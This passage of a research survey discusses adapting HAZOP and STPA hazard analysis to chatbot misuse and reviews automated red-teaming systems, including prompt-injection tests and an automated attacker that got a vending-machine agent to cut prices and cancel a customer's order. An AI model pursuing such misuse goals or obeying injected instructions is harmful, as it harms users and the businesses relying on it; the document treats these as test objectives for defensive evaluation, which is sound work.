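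Practitioners have raised the same difficulty. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each of two safety methods, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Participants wondered how either would work for a model with no defined application, or with many. Dividing the model into parts doesn't help much either because, as one researcher pointed out, a large model's functions are spread throughout it without clear boundaries.

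### Treating the policy as the intent

Developers do write down what their models should not do. They publish usage policies, and some also publish long specifications of how a model should respond. A HAZOP team could treat each rule as a design intent. If the rule is "refuse to help anyone deceive people for money", refusal becomes the function, and the guide words suggest ways it could go wrong:

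- NO: the chatbot writes the fraudulent letter.
- PART OF: it refuses to name a bank but writes the rest, with a blank for the name.
- LATE: it refuses only after most of the letter has appeared on the screen.
- AS WELL AS: it also refuses the bank's own staff.

The first three could become misuse objectives. A tester who asked for the letter once and recorded a refusal would miss the letter with the blank, so this approach could improve a category with too few objectives. But all three concern the harm the rule already names. A team that worked through the whole policy would produce a harm taxonomy with more detail under each heading, and would have little reason to think of a harm the policy's writers had overlooked. Rismani and colleagues interviewed practitioners, some of whom used their company's published AI principles in a similar way. These practitioners called the principles a "jumping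 off point", but found them too abstract to show whose interests to put first or how the setting affects the risk.

A policy also can't settle cases where the chatbot lacks the necessary information. The fraudster's request may be identical to one from an honest plumber. The policy forbids what the fraudster is doing, but a chatbot that follows it perfectly could still write the letter. Khlaaf argues that a specification of good values is only a system requirement, and that a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm.

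### Applying OTHER THAN to the purpose

The team could instead include the user and the user's purpose among the attributes, as Srivatanakul and colleagues did for their web shop. The guide word OTHER THAN would then cover the fraudster, but also every other misuse of a letter. If the function is "write text", the team is in effect asking what harm people could do with text. Answering that is brainstorming, although the worksheet does record that the team asked the question.

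The guide words help more when the function is narrower. Suppose the team takes one task: *write a reminder that a business will send to its own customer, after the bill, asking the customer to pay what they owe into the business's account.*

| Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | OTHER THAN | Someone else sends the letter | A fraudster poses as an energy company |
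| Debt | NO | The customer owes nothing | A fraudster invents a bill |
| Debt | MORE | The letter asks for too much | A builder inflates a genuine bill |
| Account | OTHER THAN | The money goes elsewhere | An employee diverts payment of a genuine bill |
| Number of letters | MORE | Thousands of letters go out | One fraudster targets a whole town |
| Time | BEFORE | The reminder arrives before the bill | A fraudster collects the money before the real business asks for it |

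Someone thinking only of invented bills could easily miss the diverted payment, in which both the customer and the debt are real. Here the guide words are more useful than open brainstorming, because each attribute limits the possible answers. However, someone first had to pick payment reminders from everything a chatbot can write, and no guide word led to that choice. A team could make that choice by deciding which harms matter most and then working back to the tasks that could cause them.

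### Starting from losses

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) works in this direction. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) dates it to 2002. Its originator, Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. Pasman and Rogers describe the idea as a hierarchy from the government and the company board down to the shop floor, in which each level controls the one below and receives information back from it.

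This approach suits accidents in which nothing fails. Two people died in 1993 when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Thomas (2018) notes that the aircraft's software worked exactly as designed. It used the weight on the main landing gear and the speed of the wheels to detect whether the aircraft was on the ground. One side touched down first and the wheels slid on the water, so the wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrust nine seconds late.

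The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps:

1. Identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is the loss of anything that a stakeholder values and finds unacceptable to lose, such as a life, money or sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows the controllers, the control actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
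3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning actions (or failures to act) that could lead to a hazard.
4. Write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen, or how a safe one could fail to have its effect.

The analyst doesn't need to say what the system is for. Indeed, the handbook warns analysts against assuming that the specified functions are safe.

### The fraudulent letter in STPA

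For the chatbot, an analyst might begin with two losses. In L-1, a member of the public loses money to fraud. In L-2, honest users lose a service they rely on. The corresponding hazards are:

- H-1: the service supplies convincing text to someone who will use it for fraud [L-1];
- H-2: the service withholds ordinary text from honest users [L-2].

H-1 doesn't always cause a loss, since the recipient may throw the letter away. The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers can control only the system. The company can't control how trusting the recipients are, but it can partly control who gets the text.

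Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the service must not supply such text, and if it does, the company must detect this and limit the damage.

The control structure might have two controllers. The chatbot decides whether to release a text, using what the user has typed and the result of an automatic fraud check. The company's misuse team decides whether to suspend an account, using warnings from the software and complaints from the public.

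*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four forms of unsafe control action: a necessary action is not given, an unsafe action is given, an action is given too early or too late, or an action stops too soon or lasts too long. Applying these forms to the two controllers suggests eight unsafe actions.

| Form | Chatbot: release the text | Misuse team: suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
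| Not given | It refuses an honest plumber's reminder (H-2) | The team leaves a known fraudster's account open (H-1) |
| Given when unsafe | It releases a payment demand to a fraudster (H-1) | The team suspends a charity that quotes scam letters as a warning (H-2) |
| Too early or too late | It releases the text before the fraud check finishes (H-1) | The team acts after the letters have gone out (H-1) |
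| Stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps writing follow-up letters after the user reveals the fraud (H-1) | The suspension ends after a day and the fraudster returns (H-1) |

The four forms act as guide words for control actions. "Not given" corresponds to NO, the timing form to EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER, and the duration form roughly to MORE and LESS applied to time. "Given when unsafe" is the useful addition, because a HAZOP team considers an action normal if it goes as intended, whereas an STPA analyst asks when the same action would cause harm. The table therefore includes the fraudulent letter even though the chatbot wrote it perfectly.

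The analyst still has to imagine those circumstances, but choosing the loss first makes the question much narrower. The analyst asks "When would releasing a text cost someone money?" instead of "What else could someone want a text for?"

The next step is to identify the causal scenarios. The user may claim to work for a bank, which the chatbot cannot check, or may ask for the letter in several harmless-looking pieces. The team may correctly suspend the account, but the fraudster may then open another.

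Or the request may look ordinary, in which case better refusals wouldn't help. The control structure suggests that the misuse team could instead notice patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation, such as one account requesting hundreds of reminders from different businesses, all with the same bank details.

The table and scenarios can supply test objectives for both controllers:

- *A person with no connection to a bank gets the chatbot to write a payment demand in the bank's name; the attempt succeeds if the letter is ready to send and directs payment to the person's own account.*
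- *A person whose account the company has suspended for fraud gets another such letter; the attempt succeeds if the service supplies it within a day of the suspension.*

A HAZOP of the function "write a letter" would be unlikely to produce the second objective, though it might if the team added account suspension as a node. STPA, by contrast, requires the analyst to include whoever controls the system.

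STPA also depends on a list, because stakeholders choose the losses and no rule generates them. If nobody had mentioned physical safety, the analysis would probably miss a stalker who uses the chatbot to coax an address out of a victim's relative. The handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten hazards, so this list resembles the broad headings of a harm taxonomy. That may be tolerable if the main gaps in taxonomies are below those headings, as the comparisons with incidents suggest.

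Drawing the control structure can be harder. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that they would struggle to do this for a model by itself. An outside tester also may not know how a company reviews and suspends accounts.

### The security version

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted the method for deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec. A team of security staff, operators and experts in the field starts from losses as before, then looks for vulnerable states and for control actions that could put the system into them. Young and Leveson wanted to shift attention from threats to the structure that lets a threat succeed. In the chatbot's case, the service is in a vulnerable state because it releases payment demands without knowing who is asking, whether that is a lone fraudster or a gang.

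That is a sensible way to choose defences, since one constraint can stop many attackers. It is less convenient for writing test objectives, which must specify an actor. STPA-Sec gives little guidance on what an attacker wants, can do and can reach. An analyst could add this by applying guide words to the actor's intent and capability, as Srivatanakul and colleagues did.

The method can also miss leaks of sensitive information. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises it for not considering security problems that aren't also safety problems. An analyst can start from the loss of sensitive information, which is one of the handbook's examples. But the third step examines control actions, and information can leak without anyone taking a wrong one. Unless the analyst also traces where the data goes, they might miss a chatbot that answers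 a permitted question with a detail from someone else's file.

### More hazards, or different ones?

The *STPA Primer* says that STPA identifies more causes than traditional techniques, including many that involve no failure. Teikari, of the Finnish research centre VTT, reviewed four comparisons relevant to this claim.

Only one included HAZOP. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, tried several methods on a real nuclear reactor design. Unknown to the analysts, an accident had already happened at a plant of that design, and only STPA found its scenario. Such an accident makes a good reference, but this was a single scenario, and Teikari's source for the result is the guide to STPA itself.

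The other three compared STPA with methods that focus on failures. For a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, STPA found more hazards and causes than an earlier FMEA, but none of the extra ones was particularly significant. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, it found every cause in an existing fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures) and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. For a new US air traffic control system, it found the communication errors in the earlier fault trees and other reasons communication might go wrong.

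Teikari reports no counts for any of the four. In the last three, the STPA came after the older analysis, so the analysts may have learned from the earlier results. Teikari also warns that few applications of STPA had taken place without Leveson or her students being directly involved.

In a later study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image program. Drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts, they analysed three stages of the program's development and use with each method. The same researcher led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

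| Stage | Failure modes found by FMEA | Unsafe control actions found by STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally complete, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units. Rismani and colleagues also had no reference list of hazards, and they describe the study as an illustration whose lists aren't exhaustive.

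STPA and FMEA both revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical requirements might tell the product team what to filter, but too late for the team to act. FMEA was especially thorough on the individual steps of a process.

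In these comparisons, the evidence that STPA finds different hazards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds more. Most of the differences concern timing, feedback and the people around the system, where one would expect a control-based method to help. None of the comparisons counted misuses. The closest example is an entry in the image study in which an artist selects an image that could harm its audience. Rismani and colleagues note that whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intent, since some art is meant to provoke. The image may be the same in either case, just as the fraudster's letter may be identical to the plumber's.

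### Analyses of AI systems

OpenAI used hazard analysis on Codex, a broadly capable early model for writing programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the model and included a short analysis of factors that could cause harm. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in full in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

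They began by testing what Codex could do, because a risk assessment normally assumes that engineers already know a system's abilities and limits. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables fairly well but struggled with four or more. They then defined four kinds of loss:

- direct harm to people, property or the environment;
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation;
- discrimination;
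- serious errors of judgement that Codex's output causes.

The team looked for hazards in six areas, including applications, system design and defence. They gave each hazard one of four severity grades and one of five probability grades, which together make 20 possible ratings.

In one sample hazard, state actors or others misuse Codex to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard catastrophic but improbable because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. That rating made it acceptable with management review. Measured ability thus partly took the place of the design intent used in a HAZOP. But the rating depended on Codex's limited ability, and current models can write whole programs. Capability tests also help less with the fraudulent letter, because honest users want the same ability that makes it dangerous.

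A year later, Khlaaf argued that the framework's areas were too general to give a systematic way of finding hazards, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework to a model with many uses. The guide word OTHER THAN has a similar problem. Anything could go under the heading "Applications", so a team still has to choose which applications to consider.

More recent work mostly adapts STPA to narrower systems. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) use STPA to check the ethics of a program that shortlists job applicants, and the possible losses include fairness and reputation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes STPA for software that contains machine learning. It treats safeguards as possible sources of harm too, since one of its unsafe control actions is a check on the model's output that suppresses correct answers.

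*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) starts from six ways in which groups of AI agents can fail, such as reinforcing one another's errors, rather than from losses. It leaves each organisation to work out the consequences, and it excludes adversarial settings. If a fraudster used several agents that cooperated perfectly to write, address and post the letters, none of the six failures would have occurred.

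The effort STPA takes may limit its use more than doubts about its value do. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes the method as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and mainly used where lives are at stake. It proposes having language models do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools, treating the language model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call as controllers whose actions could be unsafe.

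## Can language models generate the objectives?

A language model could save a team much of the labour by filling in a structured analysis, such as a HAZOP or STPA worksheet, or by proposing attackers' goals directly from a description of the system or a named type of harm. Trials of models filling in structured analyses mostly concern accidents, and they measure wrong answers more carefully than missing ones. Systems that propose goals directly already write thousands of tests, but it is hard to tell from their coverage measures which harms they leave out.

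### Filling in the worksheet

Engineers tried to automate HAZOP long before language models existed, using programs that applied fixed rules to a description of the plant. Reviewers judged only about 10 to 30% of one program's scenarios to be correct and useful, and they still had to spend time reading the rest before rejecting them.

In an early trial, Diemert and Weber (2023, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*) described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, from a tank with a single heating element to a system with valves and a second feedback loop. They then asked it questions that combined each control action and dangerous event with six STPA guide phrases, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the water leave the tank at more than 90 °C. Two experienced analysts sorted the words of each answer into correct and useful, correct but not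 useful, and incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something correct and useful | Answers with an error | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |
| All | 78 | 50 | 46 | 27% |

The error rates are out of date, since current models are far stronger than the ChatGPT of January 2023, but the trial's design has a limitation that better models don't remove. Diemert and Weber supplied both the dangerous events and the guide phrases, so they tested whether ChatGPT could judge a deviation, not whether it could find a hazard. They also told it that no other dangerous events existed. In preliminary runs without that sentence, ChatGPT had suggested others, such as water freezing in the tank. The sentence suited a trial with yes-or-no questions, but a misuse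 team would want those extra suggestions.

Later trials gave models more of the work. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write whole worksheets from one plant drawing and compared them with an expert's worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's version, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A wrong scenario can score high on similarity because it shares most of its words with the right one, such as "the water stops and the reactor cools" instead of "the water stops and the reactor overheats". The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, where an engineer might want an interlock or a relief valve.

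The valid share is only slightly higher than that of the old rule-based program, although the two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards. The four models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are also much less capable than current models.

Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) presented *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a study of a portable unit that produces drinking water, at the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They gave a model a series of prompts with worked examples, then had experts on the system review its output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They see the model as an aid in the early stages of a HAZOP. Expert review is a good test of accuracy but a weaker test of coverage, because an expert can notice a missing hazard only by thinking of it.

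Other researchers have reached similarly cautious conclusions. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPA analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced alone, and in those they produced with a method that examines how normal variations in a system's functions combine. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, reviewed 18 tools and named invented content and reduced accuracy as obstacles to automation. Misuse testers would most like to know how many of the hazards that an expert team finds are missed by a current model, but no published trial appears to report this.

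### Making the model answer every prompt

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, warns against simply asking a model for a list of hazards. The results vary in structure, and engineers can't easily trace them to the system description or review them systematically. The institute recommends a fixed workflow that engineers lead.

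The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is one such workflow. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. In one analysis it created 156 slots, and the model filled all of them with unsafe actions and marked none as inapplicable. Each action had a link to a hazard, and the software derived a safety constraint from each action. The paper acknowledges that this chain is complete "by construction", so the perfect figures result from the program's design and would be the same if the model's answers were poor.

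It is a little suspicious that no slot was rejected. Most deviations made no sense in Guiochet's robot studies, and the clinic's team discarded about two thirds of its candidates. STPA slots should make sense more often because each starts from a real control action, but a model that never rejects one may be inventing hazards to fill them. The slots also can't reveal a loss missing from the 13 the analysis started with. In a separate comparison of models from five companies, thoroughness varied more than threefold, so the choice of model matters even when the prompts are fixed.

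### Asking a model for goals

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits automated red teaming into two steps. One produces a varied list of goals, and the other trains a model to achieve them. Most work on automated attacks takes the harmful requests as given. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues reasoned that "advice on committing a crime" covers both hijacking a car and laundering money, and a chatbot that refuses one may not refuse the other.

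They got their goals in two ways. For attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, they showed a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more. The examples were deliberately "fairly random and irrelevant", such as getting the model to announce that the user has won a car. Random goals are suitable for testing these attacks because the model fails if it follows any instruction from an outsider. These tests show whether someone can steer the model, but not what a criminal would want to steer it towards.

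For unsafe answers, a model took requests from an existing collection written by human red teamers and converted them into goals. These goals can cover only what those requests covered.

In both cases, each goal comes with a criterion, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money", which a judging model uses to decide whether an attack succeeded. The goal and criterion make up much of a test objective, but they don't specify the actor. For unsafe answers, half of the reward for success depends on the criterion and half on a general moderation model that recognises familiar kinds of harmful text. If someone added the goal of getting an undeserved refund, the refund assistant's courteous reply would probably receive no reward from the moderation model. Training would then favour goals that resemble harms on the existing list.

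In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the name of a risk category. Given "hate speech", their system identifies components such as coded language and the targeting of particular groups, then places them in settings such as social media, news commentary and the workplace. For each test, it writes a description, an expected harmful outcome and an initial request. They ran it on the names of all 314 AIR-Bench categories.

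This addresses the problem of categories with too few objectives, but the system later discards some of the tests it has written. If a test repeatedly fails to produce harm, the system may replace it with one modelled on tests that succeeded. A harm that the target reliably refuses can therefore drop out of the set, although a developer would want to keep testing for it after each update. The clearest limits on coverage are the starting categories and the component models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' biases restrict the variety of tests.

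Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, add the system's functions to the starting information. Their program takes a risk category and the list of tools an AI agent can use. A model first proposes six specific outcomes. Under "leak sensitive data", for example, it might propose leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes five tests for each outcome, with the earlier tests in view so that it can vary the next one. With 16 agents and four categories per agent, this gives

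16 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 1,920 tests

Some of the tests involve a malicious user, and others a malicious email or web page. The method resembles a HAZOP in fitting the outcomes to the agent's tools, but the outcomes all fall under seven broad categories adapted from an existing benchmark. A model also removes the categories it classifies as irrelevant to each agent. If it wrongly removed "physical harm" for an assistant that requests prescriptions, all 30 tests in that category would be missing.

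### Where newer systems get their goals

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) write that most earlier work does not list its goals in advance. They warn that a model trained with a general safety classifier might learn only to elicit profanity, even if the classifier recognises many other harms. They took an explicit list of goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and used a second model to expand each goal into specific examples. "Generate malware" might become a script that deletes a user's files.

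GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer, also receives its goals. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes objectives that depend on the user's task and the available tools, such as extracting private data or deleting a directory. In one test, the researchers set the red teamer against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They gave the red teamer three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three.

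Guide words could have suggested those objectives. Applying LESS to the price gives the first, applying OTHER THAN to the stock and LESS to its price gives the second, and applying REVERSE to a customer's order gives the third. They could also have suggested objectives that aren't on the list. Applying MORE to the quantity of stock suggests leaving the business with hundreds of unsold items, and applying AS WELL AS to a reply might suggest revealing what a colleague had bought. GPT-Red might have achieved these too, but nobody had asked it to. Its success is strong evidence that it can pursue a goal, but it doesn't show whether the list of goals was complete. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

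ASPIRE, a system from Google (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), chooses more of its own goals. It starts with the role of the agent being tested, the agent's tools and the places where outside text can reach it. It then derives possible consequences from the tools that change something, the data that persists and the outputs that might expose private information. It maps how outside text could lead to each consequence and updates the map after each test. In one case, it found that an agent working with GitHub, a site for sharing code, could give an outsider lasting access to private code.

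Of these systems, this one comes closest to deriving objectives from intended functions. But it covers only part of misuse, because every test pairs a harmless user with an outsider's hidden instructions. It therefore leaves out users who have harmful intent themselves, such as the customer who wants a refund for a parcel that arrived.

### What the coverage figures measure

Researchers increasingly report coverage as well as attack success rate, but they define coverage in several ways. The table includes AutoPI (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which takes its goals from existing benchmarks and varies only the technique.

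| Work | Source of the goals | Measure of coverage or variety |
|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | A model's list, or human testers' earlier requests | Differences in the style of attacks |
| Zhou, Wu and colleagues | 314 risk categories | Spread of the texts |
| Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues | Risk categories and the agent's tools | Distinct outcomes and sequences of tool use |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | The garak tool | Success on goals withheld from training, and similarity of texts |
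| Wallace and colleagues | Objectives set for each task | Success in scenarios withheld from training |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Existing benchmarks | Share of known techniques that work at least once |
| He and colleagues | The agent's tools, stored data and private outputs | Distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment |

ASPIRE's results show why success rate alone isn't enough to compare ways of generating tests. Its "exploit" component, which builds on promising tests, succeeded in 45.5% of tests when used alone but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities. Its "explore" component, which looks for new tests, succeeded in 40.0% when used alone and found 81. A company choosing between them by success rate would have picked "exploit", which found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Using both components raised the success rate to 52.4% and the number of vulnerabilities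 to 96.

The measures can also rank defences differently. Damianakis and Psounis report that, of three defences tested against ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%.

Coverage measures are therefore useful, but each can reach a high value while an entire kind of harm is absent from the tests.

#### Cells in a grid

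Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that Damianakis and Psounis describe, looks for an attack to fill every cell of a grid of risk categories and attack styles. With ten of each, a successful attack in all 100 cells would give full coverage. If no category includes cancelling a patient's prescription, no empty cell will show that this objective is missing.

AutoPI's categories describe only techniques. On one benchmark, it made 31 of 34 techniques (91%) work against a target model, while three rivals each managed at most 22, but all four pursued goals that the benchmark supplied. The 91% also depends on how many techniques are listed. If researchers catalogued six more and AutoPI succeeded with none of them, its coverage would fall to 31 of 40, or 78%.

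Damianakis and Psounis express the danger of a partial list as an inequality. Let *R_c* be the share of attacks that a system resists in class *c*, let *C* be all the classes and *S* the ones that testers tried. Then

min *R_c* over *S* ≥ min *R_c* over *C*

The lowest resistance rate among the tested classes can only equal or exceed the system's true lowest rate. This argument has been applied to techniques, but it holds equally for harms. Suppose the clinic's assistant resists 95% of attempts at fraud, 90% of attempts to read other people's records and 20% of attempts to cancel a prescription. A team that tests only the first two would report a worst case of 90%.

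#### Distance between texts

Another approach converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a program can compare meanings. For *n* texts with embeddings *v₁* to *vₙ*, the average similarity is

(2 / *n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ cos(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*), summed over every pair

A lower average indicates more variety. Padmakumar and colleagues calculate it separately for each goal, so it measures the variety of attacks on that goal and can't reveal missing goals. Zhou, Wu and colleagues plotted embeddings of successful tests from three of 43 broader categories and found them about as spread out as tests written by people. That comparison, too, can show only whether a program matches an existing collection.

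Differences in wording are also a poor guide to differences in harm. "Refund a coat that arrived" and "refund a kettle that arrived" involve different products but the same fraud. "Send the refund to my card" and "send the refund to her card" differ by one word, but only the second steals from another customer. Damianakis and Psounis add that attackers can inflate scores based on wording by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant opening text.

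#### Distinct combinations

Counting outcomes, or combinations that include an outcome, comes closer to what a misuse tester needs. But the number of combinations can grow quickly while the number of harms stays small. For example, four harmful consequences, six methods and four environments make 96 possible combinations, and a seventh method would raise the total to 112 without adding a harm. ASPIRE's best result was also 96, though it may break down differently.

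To check for this, He and colleagues also measure how evenly the successes are spread across consequences. If a share *pₖ* of the successes falls in category *k*, and there are *K* categories, the score is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* / ln *K*

A score of 1 means the successes were spread evenly across consequences, and 0 means they all had the same consequence. ASPIRE scored 0.903 with a stronger model as the attacker and 0.593 with a smaller one, because the smaller model's successes clustered around fewer consequences. A low score is a useful warning of a narrow search, but successes divided equally among four consequences would score 1 if the list contained only those four, even if an attacker might want many others.

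SIRAJ's figures should be read with similar caution. Its tests followed an average of 28.4 distinct sequences of tool use for each pair of agent and risk category, compared with 5.8 for an existing fixed benchmark. However, SIRAJ wrote 30 tests for each pair, while the benchmark had about seven. When Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues cut their set to the benchmark's size, the average fell to 6.6. Most of the advantage therefore came from writing more tests, which is a benefit of automation but a different one from writing more varied tests.

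A sequence of tool use isn't a harm either. The clinic's assistant could take the same two steps, reading a record and sending a message, whether the message went to an employer, a journalist or a violent former partner.

#### Withheld goals

A model that succeeds on goals absent from its training has learned more than a fixed set of attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues found that training improved their model's success on such goals, including kinds that safety datasets rarely contain. Wallace and colleagues also withheld some datasets and the whole field of programming agents when they trained a later model to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

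But somebody had to write each withheld goal and give it to the attacking model at test time. The result therefore measures whether a model can pursue an unfamiliar goal, not whether it can come up with one, which is what a team worried about gaps needs to know. Even a model that scored 100% on every withheld goal might never suggest the early refill.

### Could guide words supply the missing structure?

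The systems above have rules for varying attacks and spreading tests across a list, but they mostly take the list itself from a taxonomy or a model's free suggestions. Guide words could fill part of this gap by requiring the model to consider specific departures from each function. For the shop's refund tool, a model asked for harmful consequences might answer only "unauthorised refund". With guide words, it would also have to consider a second refund for the same parcel (AS WELL AS), a refund to another person's card (OTHER THAN), a refund before the customer returns the goods (BEFORE) and a second charge in place of a refund (REVERSE).

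*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, already uses a grid of this kind. For computer science, psychology, sociology, economics and law, models draw harmful scenarios from sources such as reports of cyberattacks and financial crises. The program combines each scenario with four attack stages and three obstacles an attacker would face, giving 12 combinations per scenario. The grid makes it harder to overlook a stage, but it doesn't produce the scenarios. Guide words are applied earlier, before there is a scenario, to a function that need not have featured in any past incident.

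The evidence that structure helps is indirect. In SIRAJ, asking for all 30 tests independently gave 15.6 distinct sequences of tool use. Asking for outcomes first raised this to 18.3, and showing the model its earlier tests raised it to 28.4. The larger gain from showing earlier tests suggests that a model filling in a guide-word worksheet should be shown the rows it has already completed. In ASPIRE, removing the map of the agent reduced the success rate from 52.4% to zero on one benchmark. Neither experiment used guide words or counted the harms that were still missing.

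A sensible arrangement would use ordinary software to generate the combinations, since a program can pair every function, attribute and guide word without skipping any. The model would then propose an actor, an outcome and a success criterion for each pair, or give a reason for rejecting it. People would check the results, including a sample of the rejections. Checking all 220 of the clinic's pairs at a minute each would take less than four hours. Lee and colleagues' cheapest worksheet cost about one cent to generate, so nearly all the expense would come from reading. A better model that produced fewer false hazards would therefore be worth its higher price.

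Merging lists from several models might also help, since models vary so much in thoroughness. But as with human teams, agreement between models would be weak evidence that the lists are complete, because models trained on much the same text are likely to overlook the same things.

The worksheet would still depend on which functions the team listed, so a model could miss the manager who searches the clinic's stored conversations, just as the team did. The team could also ask the model an open question, without telling it that the team's list is complete, and add any new function or loss to the worksheet. ChatGPT's unprompted suggestion about the freezing tank is a small example of what such a question can produce.

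AI companies could test this on a small scale. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that a company without a structured method assign one or two people to analyse a single threat, and it estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. In a similar pilot, one group could list objectives using a model with guide words, while another uses the same model with an open request. Reviewers who don't know which group produced which list could then count the valid objectives that appear on only one list.
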